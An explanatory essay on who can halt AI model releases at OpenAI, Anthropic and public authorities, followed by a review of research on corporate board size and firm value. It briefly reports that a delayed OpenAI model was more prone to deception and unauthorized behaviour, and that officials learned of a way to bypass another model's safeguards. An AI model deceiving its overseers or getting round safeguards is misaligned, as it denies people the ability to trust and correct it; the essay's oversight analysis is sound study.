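# Board size, factions and AI safety oversight: what the evidence implies for bodies that can halt a model release

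## Who can halt an AI release today

A halting body is a group with formal power to delay or stop the release of an AI model. Some are committees of a company's directors, and others are public authorities. They exist because AI developers now build models that they say might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The executives who would normally approve a launch are also responsible for its revenue, so there is a case for giving someone else a say.

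Anyone setting up a body that can halt an AI release has to decide how many members it will have and how many of them must agree to a halt. Neither question has a settled answer, and the companies that have them have published little about how those bodies vote.

### Errors, votes and defaults

A halting body can make two kinds of error. It can let out a model that it should have stopped (a false release), or stop a model that was safe enough to release (a false halt). The public bears most of the harm from a false release. In a false halt, the company loses sales and users go without a product that would have done them no harm.

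The company may also argue that a false halt makes the world less safe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly argues in its risk rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to release a model, but it could still be right, so a body that halts everything is not necessarily the cautious choice.

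False halts are also harder to detect than false releases. People learn of a false release when the harm happens, but a model that was never released has no record of public use, so its makers and critics can't settle whether it would have been harmless.

A body's size is its number of seats, including any that are vacant. Its quorum is the smallest number of members who must take part for a vote to count. Its halt threshold is the number of votes needed to stop a release. Quorum and threshold together determine how few members can stop a release. Suppose a committee of five has a quorum of three, and only three members attend. If a halt needs a majority of those voting, two members can stop the release. If a halt needs three votes, all three must agree.

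The default is what happens to a release if the body reaches no decision, and it can matter as much as the vote count. Suppose a committee of four decides by majority, which takes three votes. If the release goes ahead unless the committee stops it, three members must vote to halt it. If the release needs the committee's approval, two members can stop it by withholding their votes. An absent member makes a halt harder in the first case and approval harder in the second.

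### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The best-known body that can halt a release is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which began by making recommendations to the board. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that it would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Its four members were Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, "along with the full board", oversees launches, with authority to delay one until OpenAI has dealt with the safety concerns.

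The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI became a for-profit public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central condition of their agreement to the change. According to O'Brien's (2025) Associated Press report, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit company's. He may attend all the for-profit board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee in 2024. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

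In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee. The committee now has five members if the four from 2024 all remain. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the for-profit board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

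OpenAI gave no quorum, halt threshold or default when it described the committee's powers in 2024. The phrase "along with the full board" could mean that the committee can delay a release by its own vote, or that the full board has to concur. If the board has to concur, the committee's vote would be more like a strong recommendation, and a majority of the board would decide. O'Brien describes an authority to halt releases, but Kolter told him that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which is a weaker power because a chief executive can turn down a request.

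A public record of past decisions would settle some of this, but none exists. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has ever used its power, or estimate how often it makes either kind of error.

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company's researchers raised the concerns, and that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) adds that the model did poorly on alignment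 tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch on safety grounds. It is much weaker evidence about the committee, because the concerns and the public explanation both came from staff, and a body that can halt a release is most needed when management wants to go ahead.

Other OpenAI bodies besides the committee also have a safety role. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed, published an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and wrote that all three bodies are responsible for safety oversight.

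### Anthropic's executives, board and Trust

At Anthropic, the power to stop a release lies mainly with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, staff write a periodic Risk Report on the company's models. The two then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to deploy. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders described below, receive the decision afterwards.

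In one exception, Anthropic's board and the Trust must also approve before the company goes ahead. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, yet want to proceed because its models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' systems. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The default favors a halt, because silence from either body blocks approval. However, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model, so the two bodies approve a risk assessment and do not vote on individual launches. Executives also judge initially how large a role the reasoning has played.

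Earlier versions of the policy were stricter on paper. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's current commitment is narrower. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

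Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that draws on the company's certificate of incorporation, lists who held them on October 7, 2026. Holders of common stock elect two directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock elect one, Yasmin Razavi. The Trust elects four. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of those seats, and the fourth had been empty since May.

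The empty seat removes the four-to-three majority that the board's design gives the Trust's directors. The board can now split three to three, in which case the chief executive breaks the tie. For now, the three directors chosen by the Trust could all vote against a Risk Report and still lose. The Trust's separate approval would remain as a barrier, but only in the one case where the policy requires it.

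The Trust itself has five seats. Anthropic designed it as an independent body whose members serve one-year terms and elect their successors, and the trustees hold no equity in Anthropic (2026). As of October 21, 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, the trustees were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
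- Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard University

The fifth seat was vacant. Companies trust only a small pool of people with this work. Christiano, for example, was one of the Trust's five original members and is now on OpenAI's committee.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its planned sale of shares to the public, describes how the company will be governed after the sale. Directors chosen by the Trust will still make up a majority of the board's authorized seats. A company controlled by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors, so the founders will in effect choose those directors.

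The filing is less definite about releases. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the company decides case by case, its assessments may lead it to delay, restrict or withhold a model, and a safety and risk committee of the board "helps oversee" model safety. Helping to oversee safety is a weaker role than having the power to stop a release. Sharma, who sits on international AI standards bodies, asks how the company would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the Trust, and whether the arrangement would hold up against the cost of a delay. Anthropic launched the roadshow for the share sale on November 10.

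### Other developers

GovAI counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar safety frameworks, but a framework does not necessarily establish a body that can halt a release. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sent models that reached a warning level to internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, left the decision to the company's executive officers or their delegates. Meta and xAI also published frameworks in 2025. None of these four companies' 2025 documents set out a body with a stated number of members and a stated vote for stopping a release, so outsiders cannot yet examine questions of size and threshold at such companies.

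### Public authorities

Some people think companies should not hold this power. Jackson approved of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Public authorities have begun to intervene in two quite different ways.

In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to request that a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model or restrict its availability. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, but it cannot stop a release itself.

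The Commission's voting rule is unusual in being set by public law. The EU treaties require a majority of its members, which is 14 of the 27 commissioners, but the Commission can delegate decisions to individual commissioners or officials. The default favors release because a developer does not need the Commission's approval before launching a general-purpose model.

The United States has acted faster and with less procedure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received an export control order covering two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, at 5:21 pm on June 12, 2026. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. The government's letter did not detail its security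 concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could also find them.

If Anthropic's account is right, the order was a false halt, or close to one. But Anthropic lost sales because of the order, and the government has not published its side in comparable detail. Anthropic released successors to both models in November. The order shows that a state can take a model off the market within hours, with no committee and no published threshold, and that the people affected may have little way to judge whether the decision was right.

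The table sets these bodies side by side. "Not stated" means that the document granting the power gives no figure or rule.

| Body | Seats | What it can do | Votes needed to halt | If it does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | 4 in 2024; a further member joined in September 2026 | Delay a release, "along with the full board" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 2 | Decide on deployment plans | Not stated for a disagreement between them | No approved plan |
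| Anthropic board | 7, one vacant in October 2026 | Approve or refuse a Risk Report that leans on marginal risk | Not stated in the policy; the chief executive breaks ties | No approval |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5, one vacant in October 2026 | The same approval; also elects 4 of the 7 directors | Not stated in the policy | No approval |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI (2025 frameworks) | Not stated | Internal review | Not stated | Not stated |
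| European Commission | 27 | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | 14, unless delegated | Model stays available |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 | Send an alert to the Commission | Cannot halt | No effect |
| US government, by export control order | No fixed membership | Bar access to a model | No vote | Model stays available |

### Terms from the research on company boards

The bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic are boards of directors, committees of boards, or groups that elect boards. They have no public voting record, so the obvious source of evidence on size is research on ordinary company boards, which vary in size and whose companies report results every year. That research uses two measures of success.

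Tobin's Q is a company's market value divided by what it would cost to replace its buildings, equipment and other assets today. If investors value a company at $30 billion and its assets would cost $20 billion to replace, its Q is 1.5. Researchers take a high Q as a sign that investors think the company uses its assets well. Return on assets, or ROA, is a company's yearly operating profit as a percentage of its assets. A company that earns $2 billion on assets of $25 billion has an ROA of 8%. Unlike ROA, which measures the past year's profit, Q reflects what investors expect in the years ahead.

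The main difficulty in using either measure is endogeneity. Companies choose their own board size, so it may be a result of performance, or of whatever drives performance, rather than a cause. If a company runs into trouble and its lenders insist on adding two directors to monitor it, a researcher who compares companies a year later will find the larger board at the weaker company, although the weakness came first. Similarly, companies with many unrelated businesses may want more directors to cover them all, and investors may value such companies less. Large boards and low Q would then appear together even if the extra directors never made a decision worse.

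## Board size and company value: the correlations and their critics

The claim that small boards work better than large ones began as practical advice, and researchers tested it only later. *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance* (1992), by Martin Lipton, a New York corporate lawyer, and Jay Lorsch, who taught at Harvard Business School, recommended a maximum of ten directors, and preferably eight or nine. In a survey they cited, companies had an average of twelve directors, and banks and other financial institutions had sixteen.

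Their main reason was lack of time. A typical board met fewer than eight times a year, its members rarely spent a full working day together around a meeting, and management reports took up much of that. With more than ten members, they argued, it becomes hard for everyone to speak. If an hour is left for discussion, each director on a board of sixteen gets less than four minutes, compared with seven and a half on a board of eight. Directors who seldom speak come to think that nobody expects them to. Members of a large board also know each other less well, which makes it harder to reach a real consensus or to criticize a chief executive who knows the company better than they do.

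Lipton and Lorsch drew on their own experience and offered no data on board size and results. They accepted that some larger boards work very well, and advised those companies to shrink their boards only as directors retired. They expected critics to object that a smaller board would hold a narrower range of views, and replied that five or six carefully chosen independent directors should provide enough breadth.

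The financial economist Michael Jensen set a lower limit in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and Control Systems* (1993). He thought that a board of more than seven or eight people was less likely to function well and easier for the chief executive to control. He wrongly reported that Lipton and Lorsch had also recommended seven or eight.

The chief executive's control could explain why large boards last. If extra directors only wasted time, companies would notice and remove them, but a chief executive who likes a docile board has a reason to keep it large.

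Jensen based his case for small boards on research on groups in general, not on a comparison of large and small boards. That research suggests that beyond some size, the difficulty of coordinating a group outweighs what extra members contribute. He also admired leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money. After these deals, boards shrink to about seven or eight people and the companies gain a great deal of value. But the deals also load the company with debt and give its managers a large stake in it, so nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from the smaller board.

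### Yermack's large US companies

Most later research responds to David Yermack's *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (1996). Yermack studied 452 large US industrial corporations between 1984 and 1991 and found that companies with larger boards had a lower Tobin's Q. The pattern held after he adjusted for company size, industry, insider share ownership, growth opportunities and other features of governance. Companies with small boards also had better financial ratios, and their chief executives faced stronger incentives from pay and the threat of dismissal.

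In an earlier version with a larger sample of 792 companies, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, Yermack (1994) reported that Q fell as boards grew from four directors to ten, then levelled off. In *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms*, Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998) read the chart in Yermack's published paper similarly, with large falls in value between five and ten directors and almost none between ten and eighteen.

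This shape doesn't fit Lipton and Lorsch's advice very well. They expected trouble to start at around ten members, but in Yermack's data most of the fall in company value has already happened by then. A board of ten may already have lost the benefits of frank discussion, so that an eleventh or fifteenth member does little further harm. Yermack's results also don't support the idea that boards suddenly get worse at seven, eight or nine members.

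We can also learn little from these results about very small boards. Few of Yermack's companies had fewer than six directors, and in the published paper he found no consistent relationship between board size and company value below that number. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust have about five members each, which makes them smaller than nearly all the boards in his sample.

The choice of measure also matters. Eisenberg and colleagues note that Bhagat and Black found the same negative correlation in 1996 with Yermack's measure of performance, but not with others. If large boards made companies worse at their business, the damage should appear in several measures. Yermack did find similar patterns in profitability, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

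### Small companies in Finland

Eisenberg and colleagues tested whether the pattern held for companies quite unlike Yermack's, using 879 Finnish companies, 94 of which had gone bankrupt. The median company had assets of about $800,000 and a board of three. Most of the companies had no publicly traded shares, and therefore no market value from which to calculate Q, so the researchers used return on assets relative to the industry median. Profitability fell as boards grew from two members to six. Only 56 companies had boards of seven or more, too few to say much about boards of that size.

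The correlation between board size and the profitability measure was modest, at about −0.17, so board size alone accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in profitability among companies. With operating margins in place of return on assets, the relationship stayed negative but was not always statistically significant.

The Finnish result is also hard to explain with Jensen's argument, which is about a hired chief executive who escapes the control of distant shareholders. In a small private company the manager is usually an owner too, so the board has much less of a conflict to police. Eisenberg and colleagues suggested that communication problems may start at much smaller board sizes than previously thought. That is possible, but it is unclear why five people would find it so much harder to communicate than three.

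They also offered an explanation based on who joins the board. Banks finance many small Finnish companies, and a growing company may give a bank officer a seat on its board. A bank that will be repaid either way has little to gain from a risky project that might make the owners rich, so its officer may steer the company toward safer and less profitable choices. In that case the bank officer's influence would lower the return, and the larger board would be a side effect of adding the officer. The same doubt applies to any study that counts directors without recording who they are.

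### Studies that point the other way

Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023), in *Does Board Size Matter?*, cite eight earlier studies that found a negative correlation between board size and company value, in countries including the United States, Malaysia, Singapore and several in Europe. Two studies, in the Netherlands and South Korea, found no significant correlation. Kiel and Nicholson's 2003 study of Australian companies and Adams and Mehran's work on US banks found a positive one. One of the negative studies also covers the Netherlands, so results can differ even within a single country.

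A 1999 meta-analysis by Dalton, Daily, Johnson and Ellstrand combined the results of many studies and found a positive correlation overall. They argued that a larger board gives a company more expertise and resources to draw on. But combining studies mainly reduces errors that come from chance. If most of the studies share a bias because they compare companies that chose their own boards, the combined estimate will have that bias too.

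Adams and Mehran (2008), in *Corporate Performance, Board Structure, and Their Determinants in the Banking Industry*, followed 35 large US bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) from 1986 to 1999. Their boards averaged 18 directors, compared with about 12 at non-financial companies in the same period. Those with larger boards had a higher Tobin's Q.

Adams and Mehran compared each bank with itself in different years, a method economists call fixed effects. This rules out a bank's lasting advantages, such as a well-known name or a rich home city, as the cause of the result, but not factors that change over time. Mergers were the most obvious such factor, because a bank that buys another often gives some of the other bank's directors seats on its board. On average, each bank in the sample had added directors after two such deals. Adams and Mehran therefore also looked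 at 1965 to 1985, when restrictions on banking across state lines kept mergers rare. Larger boards went with higher Q in those years as well.

The researchers expected large boards to be most useful to the most complicated banks, but did not find this when they measured complexity by a bank's operations, geography or finances. Performance improved with complexity only where more of the parent company's directors also sat on the boards of its subsidiaries. On average, about half of the parent's directors sat on the board of the main bank. Directors who sat on both boards presumably knew what was happening inside the subsidiaries, so the benefit may have come from their knowledge more than their number.

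Adams and Mehran did not claim to have shown that larger boards cause better performance. Their sample is small and covers one regulated industry, but it shows that the negative correlation is not a general law. They used this result to criticize a British review of bank governance, which had mentioned a widely held view that the ideal board has 10 to 12 members. The review supported that view with studies of foreign policy blunders and of group size in primates, which have little to do with banks.

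### Why the correlations may mislead

The disagreement between these studies is less surprising given that companies choose how many directors to have. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) surveyed the evidence in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* and accepted that board size and performance were negatively correlated. They then asked why so many companies keep large boards if they destroy value.

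Companies with large boards may be making a mistake, perhaps because large boards benefit their chief executives, in which case a limit on board size would help. Or most companies may have roughly the board they need, and some other factor may produce both large boards and low value. A limit would then be useless at best, and might deprive some companies of directors they need.

Complexity is the leading candidate for that other factor, since companies with many businesses may want more directors. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards: Does One Size Fit All?*, found that complex companies did have larger boards, with more directors from outside the company. Across all companies, Q was highest at those with very small or very large boards. Q rose with board size in complex companies and fell with it in simple ones, and the number of outside directors drove both patterns.

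Suppose, for example, that simple companies have six to ten directors, complex companies have ten to fourteen, and equal numbers of each kind have ten.

| Directors | Q of simple companies | Q of complex companies | Average Q at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | none | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | none | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 12 | none | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 14 | none | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In the last column, Q drops from 2.0 to 1.3 as boards grow from six directors to twelve, mainly because complex companies start from a lower Q, whatever the size of their boards. Among complex companies, Q is higher with fourteen directors (1.4) than with ten (1.2), so someone who saw only the last column could wrongly advise a complex company with fourteen directors to cut four of them. Adams and Mehran make a similar point about the real data, arguing that earlier samples consisted mostly of simple companies,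 which would explain why the overall correlation was usually negative.

Other researchers support part of this account. Boone and co-authors (2007) and Linck, Netter and Yang (2008) found that larger and more complex companies had a higher proportion of outside directors. This is evidence that companies fit their boards to their needs, but it doesn't show that they choose exactly the right number of directors.

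The theory depends on complexity, which is hard to measure. Researchers have usually relied on a company's size or its number of business segments. *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025), a summary of newer research on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that these measures risk confusing complexity with other characteristics of a company and miss how its operations change over time. Coles and his co-authors may therefore have found a difference between big and small companies that has less to do with the need for advice. Banks also fit the theory poorly, since Adams and Mehran found that large boards did not become more valuable as banks became more complex.

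### When performance comes first

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the objection that companies in trouble add directors. They had figures from two years earlier for 423 of their Finnish companies, so they could check whether poor results came before a larger board. Companies with poor results replaced more of their directors, but the size of their boards did not change. Yermack had reached a similar conclusion about large US companies.

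The Finnish test is useful evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it covers only two years and leaves out many young companies because they had no earlier figures to compare.

Eisenberg and colleagues also tried to separate cause from effect by estimating board size and profitability together. This method needs at least one instrument, a fact about a company that affects the size of its board but has no other influence on its profits. They used a company's age and whether it belonged to a corporate group. Adams and Mehran object that both could affect profits directly, which would make them invalid instruments. The Finnish data give this objection some support, because group membership had a stronger correlation with profitability (−0.22) than board size did (−0.17). A group might, for example, move profits between its companies for reasons unrelated to their directors.

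Past performance causes a subtler problem. Suppose a company launches a successful product. Its managers see no reason to add directors, and the product keeps selling the following year. The company then has a small board and a high value year after year, although the product explains both. Wintoki (2008), in *Two Essays in Corporate Governance*, calls this dynamic endogeneity, meaning that performance today affects both the future board and future performance. Comparing a company only with itself over time doesn't remove the problem, because the product's success is not a permanent feature of the company.

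Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012) tackled this directly, in a paper that they had first circulated as *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance* (2007). Their method starts from an equation along these lines:

Q this year = a × (Q last year) + b × (board size this year) + the company's lasting traits + chance

The key number, b, measures how much Q changes when a board gains one member. Including last year's Q accounts for momentum, such as continuing sales of the successful product. Subtracting each year's equation from the following year's then cancels out the company's lasting traits, because they are the same in both years. The resulting equation links changes in Q to changes in board size.

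This year's change in board size may still be a response to a recent shock, such as the loss of a big customer. The method therefore uses board sizes and results from several years earlier, which can't be reactions to that shock, to predict the recent changes, and relies only on the predicted part.

Wintoki and colleagues applied this method to 6,000 companies from 1991 to 2003, more than ten times as many as in Yermack's published study. They found no causal relationship between board structure, including size, and current company performance. They argued that the usual methods show such a relationship because they ignore the effect of past performance.

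This is the most serious challenge to the small-board claim among studies that use ordinary company data, but failing to detect an effect does not prove there is none. Boards change slowly, so each company provides little information about what happens when its board grows. Old board sizes may also be poor predictors of recent changes, which would make the estimates imprecise. If a director's decisions take many years to affect profits, past board size could influence today's results in a way the equation leaves out. The result is also an average across all the companies, so if large boards help complex companies and hurt simple ones, as Coles and his co-authors argue, the two effects could partly cancel.

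### How much of the small-board claim survives

Ordinary, non-financial companies with larger boards tend to be worth less relative to their assets. This correlation has appeared in enough countries that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the studies have not yet shown that removing directors would make a company more valuable, and they do not support a universal limit of seven, eight or nine directors. Yermack found no turning point at those sizes, and Finnish companies did worse with each additional member from two to six.

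The idea that large groups supervise badly has better support, because some of the evidence concerns what boards do. Hermalin and Weisbach point out that company value depends on so many things that the effect of a few board meetings a year is hard to detect. Dismissing a chief executive, by contrast, is the board's own decision. Yermack, and later Wu, found that a chief executive's chance of losing the job depended more strongly on the company's performance when the board was small. This finding is more relevant than Tobin's Q to a body that may have to overrule management and stop a release, because it concerns a board's willingness to act against the person in charge.

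Free-riding is a plausible reason. Each member of a large board knows that the others can read the board papers and ask the hard questions, so each has less reason to do it. Adams and Mehran cite research in which outside directors at large bank holding companies had more trouble with attendance than directors at non-financial companies. Larger boards went with higher value in that same industry, so large groups seem to have real drawbacks even where their benefits may be greater. Attendance is a particular concern for a body that needs a fixed number of votes to halt a release.

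Hermalin and Weisbach were cautious about the link between small boards and dismissals because they suspected that independence was the real cause. Directors who want to be independent of the chief executive may keep their board small because that makes it easier to supervise management, while a board the chief executive controls won't supervise anyone, whatever its size. If Hermalin and Weisbach are right, cutting a compliant committee from nine members to five would not make it less compliant.

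Companies seem to have moved toward smaller boards. Jenter and colleagues cite research showing that the average board of a US public company has shrunk from eleven members to nine since the 1950s, even though companies have become much larger. US companies with more than ten directors are also much more likely to reduce their boards than to enlarge them. Hermalin and Weisbach describe a study which found that companies that went public again after a leveraged buyout had smaller boards than similar companies. Their owners had strong reasons to pick a board that would raise the company's value, so their choice is some evidence that smaller boards do so.

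But these are still choices, which reflect what owners believed would work. To find out whether board size itself affects results, researchers need companies that had to add directors. A 1976 German law forced some companies to have larger boards, and Jenter and colleagues found that those companies were less profitable.

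## Tests in which companies did not freely choose their board size

Large German companies have two boards. The management board, made up of the top executives, runs the company. The supervisory board appoints, advises and monitors those executives, and can require its consent for certain transactions, such as mergers. Since 1976 the Codetermination Act has set a minimum size for the supervisory board, based on how many people the company employs in Germany. Shareholders elect half the members and employees elect the other half.

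| Employees in Germany | Minimum board | Shareholder seats | Employee seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2,000, up to 10,000 | 12 | 6 | 6, including 2 for trade unions |
| More than 10,000, up to 20,000 | 16 | 8 | 8, including 2 for trade unions |
| More than 20,000 | 20 | 10 | 10, including 3 for trade unions |

In Germany, a company that grows from 9,900 to 10,100 employees has to add four directors, unless it had already chosen a larger board than the law required. No other regulation changes at that point.

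### Companies on either side of 10,000 employees

Jenter and colleagues used this threshold to avoid the endogeneity problem. Companies with 9,800 and 10,200 employees should be similar in complexity and need for advice. If profitability drops abruptly at 10,000 employees but not at nearby sizes, the larger board is the most likely reason.

The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity. Simply comparing companies above and below the 10,000-employee threshold would mix the effect of the board with the effects of being bigger. The researchers instead fitted one straight line relating profitability to employee numbers for companies below the threshold, and another for companies above it, then measured the gap between the two lines at exactly 10,000 employees. If the line for the smaller companies reached a return on assets of 7.5% at that point, and the line for the larger companies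 started at 5%, the estimated effect of the rule would be a drop of 2.5 percentage points. The researchers measured profitability two years after counting employees, which gave companies a year to enlarge their boards and the new boards a year to affect profitability.

The main sample covers 67 non-financial companies that had 7,500 to 12,500 employees in Germany at various times between 1987 and 2016. The rule clearly affected the size of their boards. The median board had 12 members in companies below the line and 16 in companies above it, and the share of boards with at least 16 members rose from 40% to 89%. Some companies below the line had larger boards than required because they had recently shrunk and had not yet cut seats.

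At the threshold, return on assets fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 7%. Tobin's Q fell by about 0.20, compared with an average of 1.35. Q can be calculated only for listed companies, so this estimate uses about half as many observations. It is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards.

These figures understate the effect on companies that enlarged their boards, because some companies above the line had small boards and many below it had large ones. Suppose that crossing the line raises the chance of having a large board by 40 percentage points and lowers the average return on assets by 2.4 points. If the larger boards caused the whole fall, they must have lowered their companies' returns by an average of 2.4 ÷ 0.4 = 6 points. Jenter and colleagues used this method to estimate a fall of 5 to 6 points, but warned that their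 sample was too small for the figure to be reliable.

An effect that large is hard to believe, because it would mean that four extra part-time directors wiped out most of an average company's profit. *Board-Level Codetermination in Germany* (Sadowski, 2021) reports that the law requires only four supervisory board meetings a year and that most boards hold no more. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects researchers detect in them, because only a large estimate stands out from the noise. The direction of the German result is more trustworthy than its size.

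To check the result, Jenter and colleagues compared companies within 1,000 or 2,000 employees of the threshold without using fitted lines. Return on assets was still 2.3 to 2.7 points lower above the threshold. They also repeated the test at eight other employee numbers, such as 8,000 and 13,000, where the required board size stays the same. Return on assets rose at five of them, and the largest fall was 0.9 points.

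The comparison would also be biased if better managers were more likely to deliberately keep their companies below 10,000 employees, because companies above the line would then look worse for reasons unrelated to their boards. The researchers found no cluster of companies just below the line and no sign that those companies were hiring abroad instead. They suggest that staying small may be worse for a company than having a large board, or that some executives may not mind a less effective supervisor.

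The least convincing check compares the same companies above and below 10,000 employees. Return on assets was 1.2 to 1.5 points lower when a company was above that threshold than when it was below, a gap too small to rule out chance. After excluding companies that had crossed the threshold in the previous three years, the researchers found a much larger fall of 3.7 to 6.3 points. They concluded that large boards do lasting damage, beyond any disruption while new directors settle in. That is a reasonable reading, but a skeptic could point out that the weakest result came from the comparison that controls for lasting differences between companies.

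Jenter (2024) still listed the study as a working paper in an October 2024 CV, six years after first presenting it.

### The arrival of the law in 1976

By the 1980s, companies knew about the 10,000-employee threshold and could plan around it. They had much less chance to do so in the mid-1970s, because the threshold first appeared in a draft of the law in early 1974 and German labor law made quick layoffs difficult. For a second test, Jenter and colleagues therefore grouped listed companies by their number of employees in 1975, the year before parliament passed the law. They compared 38 companies with more than 10,000 employees to the 38 largest with between 2,000 and 10,000.

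Companies in both groups had to give half their seats to employee representatives, and most had to add directors, but the larger companies had to add more. Between 1975 and 1978, the median board grew from 13 to 20 members at the larger companies and from 9 to 12 at the smaller ones.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. Suppose return on assets falls from 3% to 1% at the larger companies and from 3% to 2.5% at the smaller ones. Both groups lost half a point, perhaps because of the economy or the new employee seats. The larger companies lost a further 1.5 points, which the researchers would attribute to their larger increase in board size. They excluded the years when companies were still adjusting and the Constitutional Court had not yet upheld the law.

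By this measure, the law reduced return on assets by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points and Tobin's Q by 0.04 to 0.10. The fall in Q was statistically significant when the researchers compared the two years before and after the law, but not when they compared three. They suggest that the effect on Q was small because investors had expected the law.

The fall in profitability is again suspiciously large. Return on assets, measured here using net income after interest and taxes, averaged only about 2% over the period. The average board grew by 4.3 members at the larger companies and 2.9 at the smaller ones, so a difference of 1.4 directors would have to account for the whole fall. The difference is small partly because some companies classed as small later grew large. Deutsche Babcock, for example, went from about 6,000 employees in 1975 to 26,000 in 1977 after an acquisition, and its board grew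 from 6 members to 20. Removing such companies barely changed the results.

A more serious problem is that the years just after the law took full effect, 1980 and 1981, followed the 1979 oil shock, which may have hurt the biggest companies most. The two groups' profits had moved together before the law, and matching companies of similar size did not make the fall any smaller. But profits at the larger companies seemed to recover in the third year, which fits a passing shock better than lasting damage from a large board.

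Two German tests, in different decades and with different weaknesses, gave similar results for profitability, which is the best reason to take these findings seriously.

### What the larger boards did worse

Jenter and colleagues also examined why profits were lower. Return on assets is profit per euro of sales multiplied by sales per euro of assets. At the 10,000 line, profit per euro of sales fell by about three cents, while sales per euro of assets showed no consistent change. This suggests companies with larger boards controlled their costs less well, though neither employees nor executives were paid noticeably more.

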